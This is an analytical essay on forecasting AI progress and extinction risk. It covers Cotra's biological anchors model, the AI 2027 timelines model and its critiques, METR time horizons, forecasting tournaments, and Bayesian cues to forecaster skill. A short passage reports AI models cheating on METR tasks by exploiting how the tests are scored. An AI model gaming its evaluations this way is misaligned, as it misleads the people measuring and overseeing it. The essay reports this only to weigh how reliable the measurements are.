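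People often misunderstand each other's words for probability. Mellers and colleagues cite research in which the middle half of people's interpretations of "possible" spanned as much as 43 percentage points. The meaning also depends on the subject. For example, most people think "a good chance" of being assaulted sounds more likely than "a good chance" of rain. A company that calls the risk of extinction "low" therefore cannot assume readers will understand the word as they would in a weather forecast.

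In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested whether numerical probabilities bias national security professionals. People who received the numbers became more cautious about risky actions and more willing to gather information. People who had to produce the numbers themselves became more overconfident, especially those who were poor at estimating. This supports the worry about false precision, but only for the people making the estimates.

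The official intelligence scale removes much of the ambiguity by giving each probability phrase a defined range. It works poorly for AI extinction because its lowest category, "remote", covers everything up to 5%. Both the AI experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% estimates from the 2022 tournament would count as "remote", hiding an eightfold disagreement. Categories that each cover a factor of ten, such as 0.1% to 1% and 1% to 10%, would separate them without implying that anyone can tell 3% from 4%. According to Murray and colleagues, a 2025 proposal for assessing AI risks uses broad bands of this kind.

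A forecaster can also give a range with a single figure to show how far further research could move her estimate. If two forecasters both say 5%, the one who expects that research could move her anywhere between 1% and 40% has more reason to pay for it than the one who expects to stay between 4% and 6%.

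## How models and judgment have fared in forecasting AI progress

Nobody can check forecasts of AI catastrophe against outcomes yet, but some forecasts of AI progress are old enough to check. The two best-known explicit models of when advanced AI will arrive date from 2020 and 2025. The 2020 model now looks too slow, and progress has so far lagged behind the scenario published with the 2025 model. People who forecast by judgment have also made large errors, mostly by underestimating progress.

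### The biological anchors model

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated when somebody could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning software that could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, or 20% to 30% a year. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that her model treats computing power as the main bottleneck, so it can use a measurable quantity to estimate a date. The forecast date is when the computation available for training an AI system exceeds the computation required.

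*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) uses six comparisons with biology to estimate the computation needed to train transformative AI. One uses the computation a human brain performs while growing up. Another adds up the computation in every brain in evolutionary history, counting only nematode worms because other animals barely affect the total. A third uses the size of the human genome. The other three assume a neural network comparable to the brain, and differ in whether it has to learn to plan over seconds, weeks or years. These three have a combined weight of 65%, according to CeSIA, a French AI safety center. Cotra gave the first three a combined 25% and left 10% for the chance that all six estimates were too low.

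The computation available depends on how much companies spend, how fast chips get cheaper, and how much better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result. Multiplying these trends gives the growth in "effective compute". In a simplified version, if the requirement is R, the largest current training run is A, and effective compute grows by a factor g each year, the wait in years is

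t = log(R/A) / log(g).

GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. If transformative AI needs 10³⁵ operations and effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it would take 12 / log₁₀(3.6), or about 22 years, to get from GPT-3 to that level.

Cotra's full model used a wide range of requirements and assumed that spending growth would eventually slow. It gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. She rounded the median to 2050. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* points out how much the answer moved when she changed her assumptions:

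| | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| Median year | 2090 | 2050 | 2040 |

### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) argues that facts about brains are almost useless for predicting when people will build AI. He imagines a conversation with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that strong AI would arrive around 2010. Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10 trillion operations a second and that supercomputers would match it by about 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

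Yudkowsky argues that the arrival date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec graphed only the first. Yudkowsky compares this method to noticing that a brain uses 20 watts and predicting human-level AI once computers can draw 20 watts. Nobody would take that prediction seriously, because machines use electricity so differently from brains, and he thinks they also use computation differently. Cotra counted the computation needed to train a brain-like system as well as to run one, but Yudkowsky considers this the same mistake.

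In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky (2021) says the biological anchors model is useful mainly as a soft upper bound on when transformative AI will arrive. Once companies can afford to build it by brute force, somebody will probably have done so or found a cheaper way. This use of the model doesn't require predicting which method will succeed. Yudkowsky had argued that the bound fails if brute force cannot work. He suspected that a scaled-up version of GPT-3's design would stall at about the level he expected of GPT-4.

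Events since then have supported Karnofsky on this point. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten, finds that progress has come largely from more computation and that no new paradigm has replaced deep learning. Developers have also changed their training methods, so this was not a test of GPT-3's exact design. But effective compute has tracked AI progress well, and no one would claim the same for power consumption in watts.

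The "upper bound" reading also makes the model harder to fault, because an early arrival would not count against it. Cotra's report was bolder. She saw reasons to expect her dates to be too late and others to expect them to be too early, and concluded that readers should treat them as a rough central estimate.

Yudkowsky also cited a half-joking rule that AI forecasters always predict strong AI in thirty years, as Cotra had. Karnofsky replied that his own median was forty years and that other readers of Cotra's report had settled on fifteen or fewer. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 project, reportedly put inputs he found more plausible into Cotra's spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. This variation answers the joke, but Yudkowsky objected that if the same model can produce 2030 or 2050, people may be choosing inputs to match their intuitions.

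### The input Cotra researched least

Alexander thinks Cotra's premises held up well but her median forecast was about twenty years too late. Most of the error came from her estimate of algorithmic progress, which she had warned readers she had spent less time on than any other main part of the model.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image-recognition programs. By 2019, researchers needed about 44 times less computation to match the performance of AlexNet, a program from 2012, which meant the computation needed had halved about every 16 months. Cotra suspected that progress toward transformative AI would be slower, because researchers could not work on it as directly as on a fixed test, so she lowered the rate to about 30% a year. According to Astral Codex Ten, the actual rate has been about 200% a year, because later research found much faster progress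 on hard tasks than on easy ones like matching AlexNet.

The simplified formula shows how much each part of the error matters. The table shows how long effective compute would take to grow a trillionfold under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Annual growth in effective compute | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| With the image study's unadjusted rate | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| With the later estimate of algorithmic progress | 8.3-fold | 13 |
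| With later estimates of every input | 10.7-fold | 12 |

Cotra's adjustment accounts for about four of the ten years between the first and last rows. Another five come from relying on a study of an easy task. So her judgment made the forecast worse, but a forecast based on the data alone would also have been misleading.

Publishing the model helped others find the weak point. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed that little research supported the figure for algorithmic progress, though he thought the model depended mainly on whether chips kept improving. Two years after the report, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organization Apollo Research argued that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected. He added that her model understated uncertainty because it used single values instead of ranges for important trends.

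*Takeoff speeds update* (2025) revises Tom Davidson's model, a successor to Cotra's in which AI speeds up its own development. The original version predicted full automation of the economy around 2040. Newer data on computing and algorithms moved this to late 2034. Assuming instead that AI systems of 2024 could already automate 2.5% of AI research tasks moved it to 2032. Both changes together gave late 2028, before accounting for limits on spending. The 2.5% figure is a judgment, which the update describes as hard to base on evidence, but it moved the date more than the newer data did.

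Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress can already be called wrong, but it is still too early to say the same of her median date for transformative AI. Transformative AI has not arrived, so Alexander compares her median with other people's current forecasts. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025) calls the model's estimates absurd. In reply, the pseudonymous blogger titotal said nobody yet knows whose dates were bad. Another commenter, Matthew Barnett, noted how demanding Cotra's definition of transformative AI is and gave 2045 as his own median.

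### Forecasts made by judgment in the same period

In the same discussion, Toby Ord reported older forecasts that did not come from a model. In 2017 he had asked staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to draw curves showing how likely AGI was by each year. Their eight medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle value, 2034, is much closer than Cotra's 2050 to most forecasts made in 2026.

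This counts in favor of judgment, but Ord gave the figures in response to an accusation that Oxford researchers had been too slow to expect AGI. Someone whose old forecasts looked worse would have had less reason to mention them. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, recalled in the same discussion that some leading researchers in 2017 expected AGI within five years, which was too soon. Yudkowsky himself wrote in 1999 that the most realistic date for self-improving AI to transform the world was 2020.

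A comparison by Epoch AI, which includes a survey from 2022, sets several models beside forecasts made mainly by judgment:

| Forecast | Year with a 10% chance | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| *Models* | | |
| Biological anchors | 2031 | 2052 |
| Semi-informative priors | 2044 | After 2100 |
| Whole brain emulation | 2047 | 2064 |
| Weighted average of five models | 2032 | 2089 |
| *Judgment* | | |
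| AI Impacts survey of researchers | 2029 | 2059 |
| Metaculus users | 2025 | 2039 |
| Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters | 2024 | 2043 |
| Cotra's own view | 2026 | 2040 |

If AGI arrives in the 2030s, most of the judgments will have been closer than any of the models. But the definitions of AGI varied, and the judgments were not independent of the models. Cotra revised a view she had formed with the help of her model to reach her median of 2040, and other forecasters had read her report. Averaging the models also made the forecast much later, partly because some of them almost entirely ignored the details of AI technology.

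A more detailed model is not necessarily more accurate. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted in about 2000 that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s, using little more than trends in computing and an estimate of the brain's speed. Moravec used the same approach and revised his date from 2010 to 2040. If Kurzweil and Legg turn out to be right, their crude calculations will have been more accurate than Cotra's long report, though possibly by luck.

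### The model behind AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a story in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. A separate timelines model forecast when an AI system would first code better than the best human engineers at AI companies, which is the story's first major milestone.

The model had two versions. One extended the trend in time horizons, the research nonprofit METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. The other estimated when AI would reach the top scores on a set of research engineering problems, then added time for the differences between those problems and a real engineer's job. Both versions ran many simulations with inputs drawn from ranges, and their median dates were 2027 and 2028.

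Many runs of the first version assumed "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, n doublings take

5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 50 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

This total can never exceed 50 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite in just over four years, however short it is at the start. An AI system that can currently do 15-minute tasks needs ten doublings to reach 256-hour tasks, which takes 33 months. One that can only do one-second tasks needs about twenty doublings but gets there only 11 months later. With ordinary exponential growth, the two would take 50 and 100 months. The superexponential assumption therefore makes the result depend much less on what AI can do today.

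titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, examined the equations and the roughly 300 lines of code behind them. A computational physicist by profession, he wants a model to have either a strong theoretical justification or a good fit with existing data before anyone acts on it, and his main complaint was that the superexponential curve had neither. The AI 2027 team helped him check his article for errors and had already released a revised version in June. He thought it met some of his objections but that most still stood.

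*The practical value of flawed models*, written by an admirer of both sides, largely accepts the criticism of the curve. Its author had tried the code before the critique appeared and set the probability of superexponential growth to almost zero, but had not realized how oddly the curve behaved. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* finds much of the critique useful but argues that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data.

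Eli Lifland, a co-author of the model, defended it as the least bad one available and said publishing it let people like titotal improve on it. A critic answered that a bad model can be worse than none, citing the economist Paul Samuelson's predictions that the Soviet economy would overtake America's. Both can be right, since a flawed model can help specialists find mistakes while misleading readers who see only the date it predicts.

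In April 2025, Lifland's own median for the coding milestone was 2030, two or three years later than the date from the model he co-authored, because he thought the model might be wrong or leave something out. His median for AGI moved from 2031 to 2033 that July, after corrections to the model.

### Revisions and the authors' own grading

The AI Futures Project replaced the model in December 2025. Three months later, it reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI system counts as an automated coder if an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The forecast changed partly because of a new version of METR's measurements and results from newer AI models.

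By August 2026, the team was combining forecasts based on time horizons, AI companies' revenue and uplift (how much AI speeds up programmers). *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) gives uplift the most weight because it is clearer how much uplift an automated coder would provide, though it acknowledges that time horizons are easier to measure. The final date therefore depends on a judgment about whether relevance or ease of measurement matters more.

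The team also graded its story in February 2026 and updated the grading in July. In February, it estimated that measurable progress during 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on track. At 65% of the pace, an event that the story placed in March 2027, 23 months after publication, would happen after about 35 months, in March 2028.

That is a respectable result for such a specific forecast, though the forecasters graded themselves. It is also stronger evidence about the story than about the model, because the story describes one possible path, while the model gives a range of dates, and a slow year would be compatible with much of that range. The 65% figure doesn't show that titotal was right about the curve either, because growth can start slowly and accelerate later.

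### Judgment inside METR's time horizons

METR estimates how long each of its tasks takes a skilled human, then finds the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. The result depends on which tasks METR chooses, how it estimates human times, and what it counts as success, so it may not settle disputes between forecasters.

Cotra, who now works at METR, used the measure in January 2026 to forecast that the best AI model would have a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of 15 to 40 hours. The leading model at the time had a time horizon of about five hours. She assumed roughly two doublings a year, which gave 20 hours, and added a little in case progress was speeding up.

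By March she thought the forecast was far too low. In Ajeya Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she works out what she would have predicted from different parts of the record:

| Period used for the trend | Time for the horizon to double | Predicted horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 212 days | 16 hours |
| Since 2024 | 118 days | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | About 3.5 months | 54 hours |

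The arithmetic is the same in each row, so the threefold difference comes from the judgment about how much history is relevant. She now suspects the most recent year would have been a better guide. That is easier to see in hindsight, and a forecaster who always followed the latest year would overreact to temporary bursts of progress.

She changed her mind because of Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model released in February. METR first estimated its time horizon at about 14.5 hours, then corrected an error in its statistical modeling on March 3 and reduced the estimate to about 12. The correction is small compared with the 95% confidence interval, which runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had only 19 tasks that would take people more than eight hours. It had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the other 14.

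Cheating causes an even larger discrepancy. AI models sometimes pass a test by exploiting how it is scored instead of doing the work. METR's June 2026 figures for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored such attempts. That 24-fold range is about four and a half doublings, or a year and a half of AI progress at one doubling every four months.

The higher figure might suit someone who wants to know what the AI model could do if it stopped cheating, and the lower one someone who needs work they can rely on. A forecast of 24 hours would have been too optimistic or far too pessimistic, depending on which figure is used. This problem also affects forecasting models that use time horizons as an input, like those from the AI Futures Project.

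Other measures need similar decisions. Cotra predicted that AI companies' combined revenue would roughly triple in 2025, but according to the official resolution it grew almost sevenfold, to about $30.5 billion. She suspected that the 2024 figure of $4.5 billion was too low. Using the $6.4 billion a friend suggested, revenue grew less than fivefold, which is closer to her prediction.

### Panels of experts and superforecasters

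The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament is a larger test of judgment because its participants both estimated the risk of human extinction and answered short-term questions. Several of the AI questions had resolved by 2025.

Both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. On three benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading, the experts gave an average probability of about 30% to the results that occurred, and the superforecasters gave 12%.

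These misses suggest that skill at forecasting geopolitics does not fully transfer to AI. Superforecasters usually do well by assuming the world will change slowly, but that habit leads to errors when a technology improves unusually fast. The experts' advantage was limited to AI, and the two groups were about equally accurate across all the tournament's resolved questions.

In 2026, the institute reported a similar problem with a newer panel, finding that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Experts have sometimes overestimated progress too. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded an earlier survey in which AI researchers gave dates for 32 milestones. Their median forecast was that AI would provide phone banking as well as a human by 2022, but Asterisk did not count this as achieved. It also warns that deciding when AI first did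 something is hard and subjective.

The institute found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of existential risk. Their accuracy in this tournament therefore does little to settle the dispute over extinction.

### How much the record can settle

The forecasts provide less evidence than their number suggests, because many depend on how quickly AI improves. Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress and the panels underestimated benchmark performance, so both expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. If the errors in n forecasts have an average correlation of r, the forecasts contain about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. For example, twenty forecasts whose errors have an average correlation of 0.5 contain about as much information as two independent ones.

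Recent revisions are correlated too. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved forward by more than a year, and Cotra abandoned a forecast she had made seven weeks earlier. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised its author's probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. He reached the new figure by judgment and called such guesses "pretty reflectively unstable". All three forecasters were responding to the same few AI models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings.

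The record also doesn't cleanly separate models from judgment. Cotra adjusted her data by judgment, Lifland adjusted his model's date, and the Metaculus users could consult either model. Nobody randomly assigned forecasters to build a model, so the better forecasts may have come from people who followed AI more closely.

Even a method that predicted AI progress perfectly might fail to predict catastrophe. Suppose a superforecaster's 0.38% estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 assumes a 50% chance that anyone builds sufficiently powerful AI by then. If she became certain that someone would, and changed no other assumption, her estimate would double to 0.76%, about a quarter of the experts' 3%. The rest of the gap would come from disagreement about whether people could keep control of the AI, which benchmark scores and time horizons do not measure.

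## What a published model tells an observer about its author

A reader comparing two estimates of the risk from AI has to rely partly on what she can tell about their authors. She can easily see whether an author has published a model. How much this should count depends on how much more often good reasoners publish models than poor ones do.

### How far a model should move a reader

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that an unfamiliar author reasons well about AI risk. She also believes that 60% of good reasoners publish a model, compared with 40% of poor ones. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured any of them. Bayes' rule gives

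P(good given model) = (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.18 / 0.46 = 39%.

Seeing the model raises the observer's estimate that its author is a good reasoner by only nine percentage points. Out of 1,000 such authors, 460 would publish a model, and 280 of those would be poor reasoners.

The table keeps the 30% starting point and changes the other two figures.

| Good reasoners who publish | Poor reasoners who publish | Chance the author is good, given a model | Chance the author is good, given no model |
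|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 72% | 16% |
| 60% | 40% | 39% | 22% |
| 60% | 55% | 32% | 28% |
| 40% | 60% | 22% | 39% |

A published model is strong evidence that its author reasons well only if poor reasoners rarely publish one, perhaps because critics would quickly expose their mistakes. It is weak evidence if everyone in a field publishes models, or if people publish them mainly because outsiders distrust them, as Porter's history of the Army engineers suggests. The lack of a model is also weak evidence about someone as well known as Hinton, because people quote him anyway. If overconfident people were especially fond of calculation, a model would be evidence of worse reasoning.

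Nobody can fill in this table for AI catastrophe, because sorting authors into good and poor reasoners would require knowing how their forecasts turned out. Researchers have that information for political forecasts and have used it to test similar cues.

### What accurate forecasters write

Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, used software to score people's written explanations for their forecasts. One program estimated the probability that an explanation used a comparison class. It looked for words such as "year", "average" and "last", and its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.52. Another program measured how much a writer weighed opposing considerations.

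In a 2019 tournament with 485 paid forecasters, accuracy correlated at 0.18 with using comparison classes and 0.20 with weighing both sides. It correlated at only 0.11 with giving many reasons for a single conclusion, about the same as with writing more. In 1,948 yearly records from the Good Judgment Project, the correlations were 0.32 for comparison classes and 0.28 for weighing both sides. These correlations may be higher partly because the records include people who had training or worked in teams, which improved their accuracy and changed how they wrote.

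These correlations can be compared with the invented figures in the Bayes calculation. If a cue and accuracy both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r, the share of people above the median on the cue who are also above the median in accuracy is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

The figure is 60% for r = 0.32 and 56% for r = 0.18. So even the strongest cue in the study would separate the better half of forecasters from the worse half about as well as the 60% and 40% in the example do.

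Neither program looked for explicit models, although the project's training encouraged their use. The closest evidence is still the inconclusive tick-box data from Chang and colleagues, which may not be very reliable. When Karvetski and colleagues checked the box for comparison classes against the text, the two measures correlated at only 0.29. The box also predicted accuracy less well than the text, by 0.15 to 0.33.

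In its last year, the project also told some randomly chosen forecasters that it would assess how well their explanations followed the training guidelines. Karvetski and colleagues estimate that this added about 21 words to each explanation but improved accuracy by only 0.04 standard deviations. Working in a team added about 9 words and improved accuracy by 0.18 standard deviations. An audience that rewards visible reasoning may therefore get more of it without getting much better forecasts.

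Good explanations and accurate forecasts can also come from different people. RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices* interviews two participants in one of its small tournaments. Chris Adams wrote the best explanation in September, while Joseph Matveyenko had the best accuracy score from May through September. Matveyenko starts from a base rate and builds quantitative models, which is a point in favor of models, but he is only one forecaster.

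### Past accuracy as evidence

In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) report that a forecaster's record predicts her accuracy much better than her personal characteristics do. They used two seasons of a later US intelligence tournament, one with 326 volunteers and one with 547 people recruited through an online job site. Intelligence tests, thinking style, political knowledge and demographic details together explained 14% of the differences in accuracy in the first season and 11% in the second. Adding past accuracy and activity raised these figures to 57% and 53%.

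A fairer test is whether the same information predicts accuracy on new questions:

| Information used | Correlation with later accuracy, season 1 | Correlation with later accuracy, season 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal characteristics | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Past accuracy | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.39 | 0.54 |

Once the researchers knew how accurate people had been, knowing their characteristics added no information. The researchers did not measure whether anyone built models, so a model could in principle add information that these characteristics do not. But a reader who already has a good record of someone's accuracy should expect most other cues to matter less.

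A forecaster's track record need not be long to be informative. Himmelstein and colleagues found that past performance became the most useful information after 20 questions had resolved. In the Good Judgment Project, Mellers and colleagues picked out the best and worst 100 forecasters after 25 questions had closed, when people had answered about 15 each. Over the rest of the two years, the two groups' scores differed by an average of about half a standard deviation.

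A tournament record mostly shows how well someone forecasts quickly. *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that nearly all tournaments have at least 30 questions, because organizers need that many to identify the best forecasters. Few people can spend ten hours on each. Someone who reasons unusually well when given months to study one subject could have a mediocre tournament record, but a long report like Carlsmith's might reveal that ability.

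### The appeal of precise numbers

If readers find numbers persuasive, poor reasoners have a motive to supply them. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* reports experiments by Daniel Oppenheimer and two colleagues. In one, people judged those who gave answers such as "2,611 miles" to be more confident than those who gave answers such as "2,600 miles". In a second, 163 paid participants guessed the prices of various items after hearing suggestions like "$60" or "$63", then chose advisers for later rounds. They preferred people who had given precise figures.

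There is some reason to prefer precise estimates. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that they tended to be more accurate, and that precision revealed something about people's confidence that their own ratings of it did not. But anyone can add digits to an estimate, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* warns that charlatans could use false precision to appear expert.

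The effect of precision depends on the speaker and the setting. Zhang and Schwarz (2013) report from earlier work that precision stops influencing people when they have reason to doubt a speaker's expertise or honesty. A detailed probability of AI catastrophe might therefore impress an author's admirers but not skeptics. It can also invite ridicule. Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, imagines someone responding to a 12% forecast of famine in South Sudan with "Sure, Nostradamus – 12% exactly". *Context, precision, and social perception* found in two experiments that the impression a precise number makes depends heavily on context.

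Using a number instead of a word does not make a forecaster more credible overall. In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019), participants read a financial adviser's forecast of whether a stock would rise substantially. Some read that a rise was "unlikely" and others that it had "about a 20% chance" (25% in the second experiment). They then learned what happened and rated the adviser. If the stock rose, the adviser who had used a number seemed more credible, by 0.96 standard deviations in an experiment with 258 people and 0.80 in one with 601. If it did not rise, the adviser who had said "unlikely" seemed more credible, by 0.80 and 0.46 standard deviations respectively. Using a number or a word made no difference when the forecast probability was high.

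Collins and Mandel think this is because "unlikely" sounds like advice not to buy, while "20%" is neutral, so a forecaster who says "unlikely" gets more credit when the advice works out and more blame when it doesn't. If the same is true of AI risk, then as long as no catastrophe happens, someone who called one "unlikely" will seem more credible than someone who said 20%, even if they meant the same thing. None of these experiments tested whether showing the calculation behind a number makes its author more persuasive.

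### Numbers and reasons from language models

Producing a probability with an interval and an explanation used to take at least some thought. In November 2026, Kauk got all three from each of 241 language models. His prompt asked for the probability of AI catastrophe, a 90% confidence interval, the most likely cause, and a justification of up to 150 words. He started all 3,330 requests on one day, and 97% produced a valid answer.

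Kauk doubts that the language models' answers are independent judgments, partly because developers' training choices probably shaped them. A reader might still take some features of the answers as signs of careful thought. When Kauk set the models to reason for as long as possible, the upper ends of their ranges averaged 2.7 percentage points higher than at medium effort, while their best guesses barely changed. More expensive models gave higher estimates, rising from 7.0% for a typical model at the low end of the price range to 13.2% at the high end. The models gave loss of control as the cause in 88% of answers.

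The same model also gave different answers when run repeatedly at the same setting. These differences accounted for nearly half of the variation among single answers, so someone who wanted a higher or lower number could ask again.

Kauk describes his measurements as inexpensive, so it is reasonable to infer that anyone can now easily produce a numerical rationale. However, his study did not test this, and a short justification is simpler than a staged model. In AuditForecast, a language model builds the calculation, which suggests that full calculations are getting easier to produce too.

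If models were easier to produce, publishing one would be weaker evidence about its author. Suppose the share of good reasoners who publish a model rose from 60% to 65%, and the share of poor reasoners who do so from 40% to 55%. Seeing a model would then raise a reader's probability that its author is a good reasoner from 30% to 34%, instead of to 39%. The author may have checked every step of a model that AI helped to write, but the reader can't tell this from the model's existence.

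### Looking inside the model

The contents of a model can be much more informative than its existence. A reader can start by checking whether the author tested how the result changes with the inputs. Carlsmith did this, and his range of about 1% to 40% shows his uncertainty far better than his 5% estimate does. A forecaster who worked backward from a preferred answer has less reason to publish such a test, because it might show how little supports that answer.

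A reader can also look for weaknesses that the author has pointed out. Cotra warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress, so readers knew where to look for the error in her forecast. The results on weighing both sides modestly support this cue, though they come from short explanations of political forecasts. A general admission that "all models are wrong" is much less useful, since any author could add it without examining the model.

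An author's response to criticism is harder to fake, because someone else chooses the objection. After critics objected to *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, its author published new figures that partly supported them. The AI Futures Project helped titotal check his critique of its AI 2027 model.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that critics find a serious error in a published model, and that 50% of good reasoners who publish models would correct it, compared with 20% of poor ones. A correction is then 2.5 times as likely from a good reasoner, so it raises the reader's estimate that the author is a good reasoner from 39% to 62%. If the author ignores the error, the estimate falls to 29%, slightly below what it was before the reader saw any model, so publishing a model can count against an author who doesn't correct it.

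No study seems to have tested whether people who correct their models forecast better. The nearest evidence is about how often people revise their forecasts, and it is only indirect, because revising a forecast after reading the news is easier than admitting a mistake in one's own reasoning. In the first season studied by Himmelstein and colleagues, the number of forecasts people made predicted their later accuracy better than their past accuracy did, until about 40 questions had resolved. That number partly reflects how often they revised their forecasts.

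Corrections can mislead too. An author may fix trivial errors while leaving a doubtful central assumption alone, or offset a correction by adjusting another input so that the total stays the same. Readers can detect this only if the author keeps the old versions available and explains each change.

### What a forecaster without a model can offer

Someone who relies on tacit judgment cannot show a sensitivity test but can offer a record of past predictions, which need not be percentages. Mandel and Barnes (2018), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, collected 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports and converted 2,013 that used words such as "likely" into probabilities. These forecasts were very well calibrated and good at separating events that happened from those that did not, though the analysts were underconfident. A reader could score an AI researcher's old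 statements in a similar way if their wording was clear enough to convert, unlike Coxon's "could kill us all".

A forecasting record can also cover longer periods. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored judgments made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not on every subject. The study chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, so it offers limited support for long-range forecasts about a fast-changing technology. It does show that an expert's long-term judgment can be more accurate than an outsider's, even on a dangerous technology.

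People who estimate risk without a model can also commit themselves in advance. Lewis recommends stating how much an estimate is likely to change with further thought or evidence. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and expects her estimate to stay between 8% and 12% for a year has made a claim that readers can check. If she says 40% six months later without any major news, readers learn that her judgment was less settled than she thought.

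Experts could take a version of the test that SaferAI gave its reviewer, who disputed all three of the probabilities the team had secretly falsified. An AI researcher who cannot explain her view of how dangerous systems behave could read twelve accounts of experiments, some with altered results, and say which ones look wrong without having to explain why. A good score would show that her intuition about current systems is at least partly accurate, but it would be much weaker evidence about whether people could control far more capable ones.
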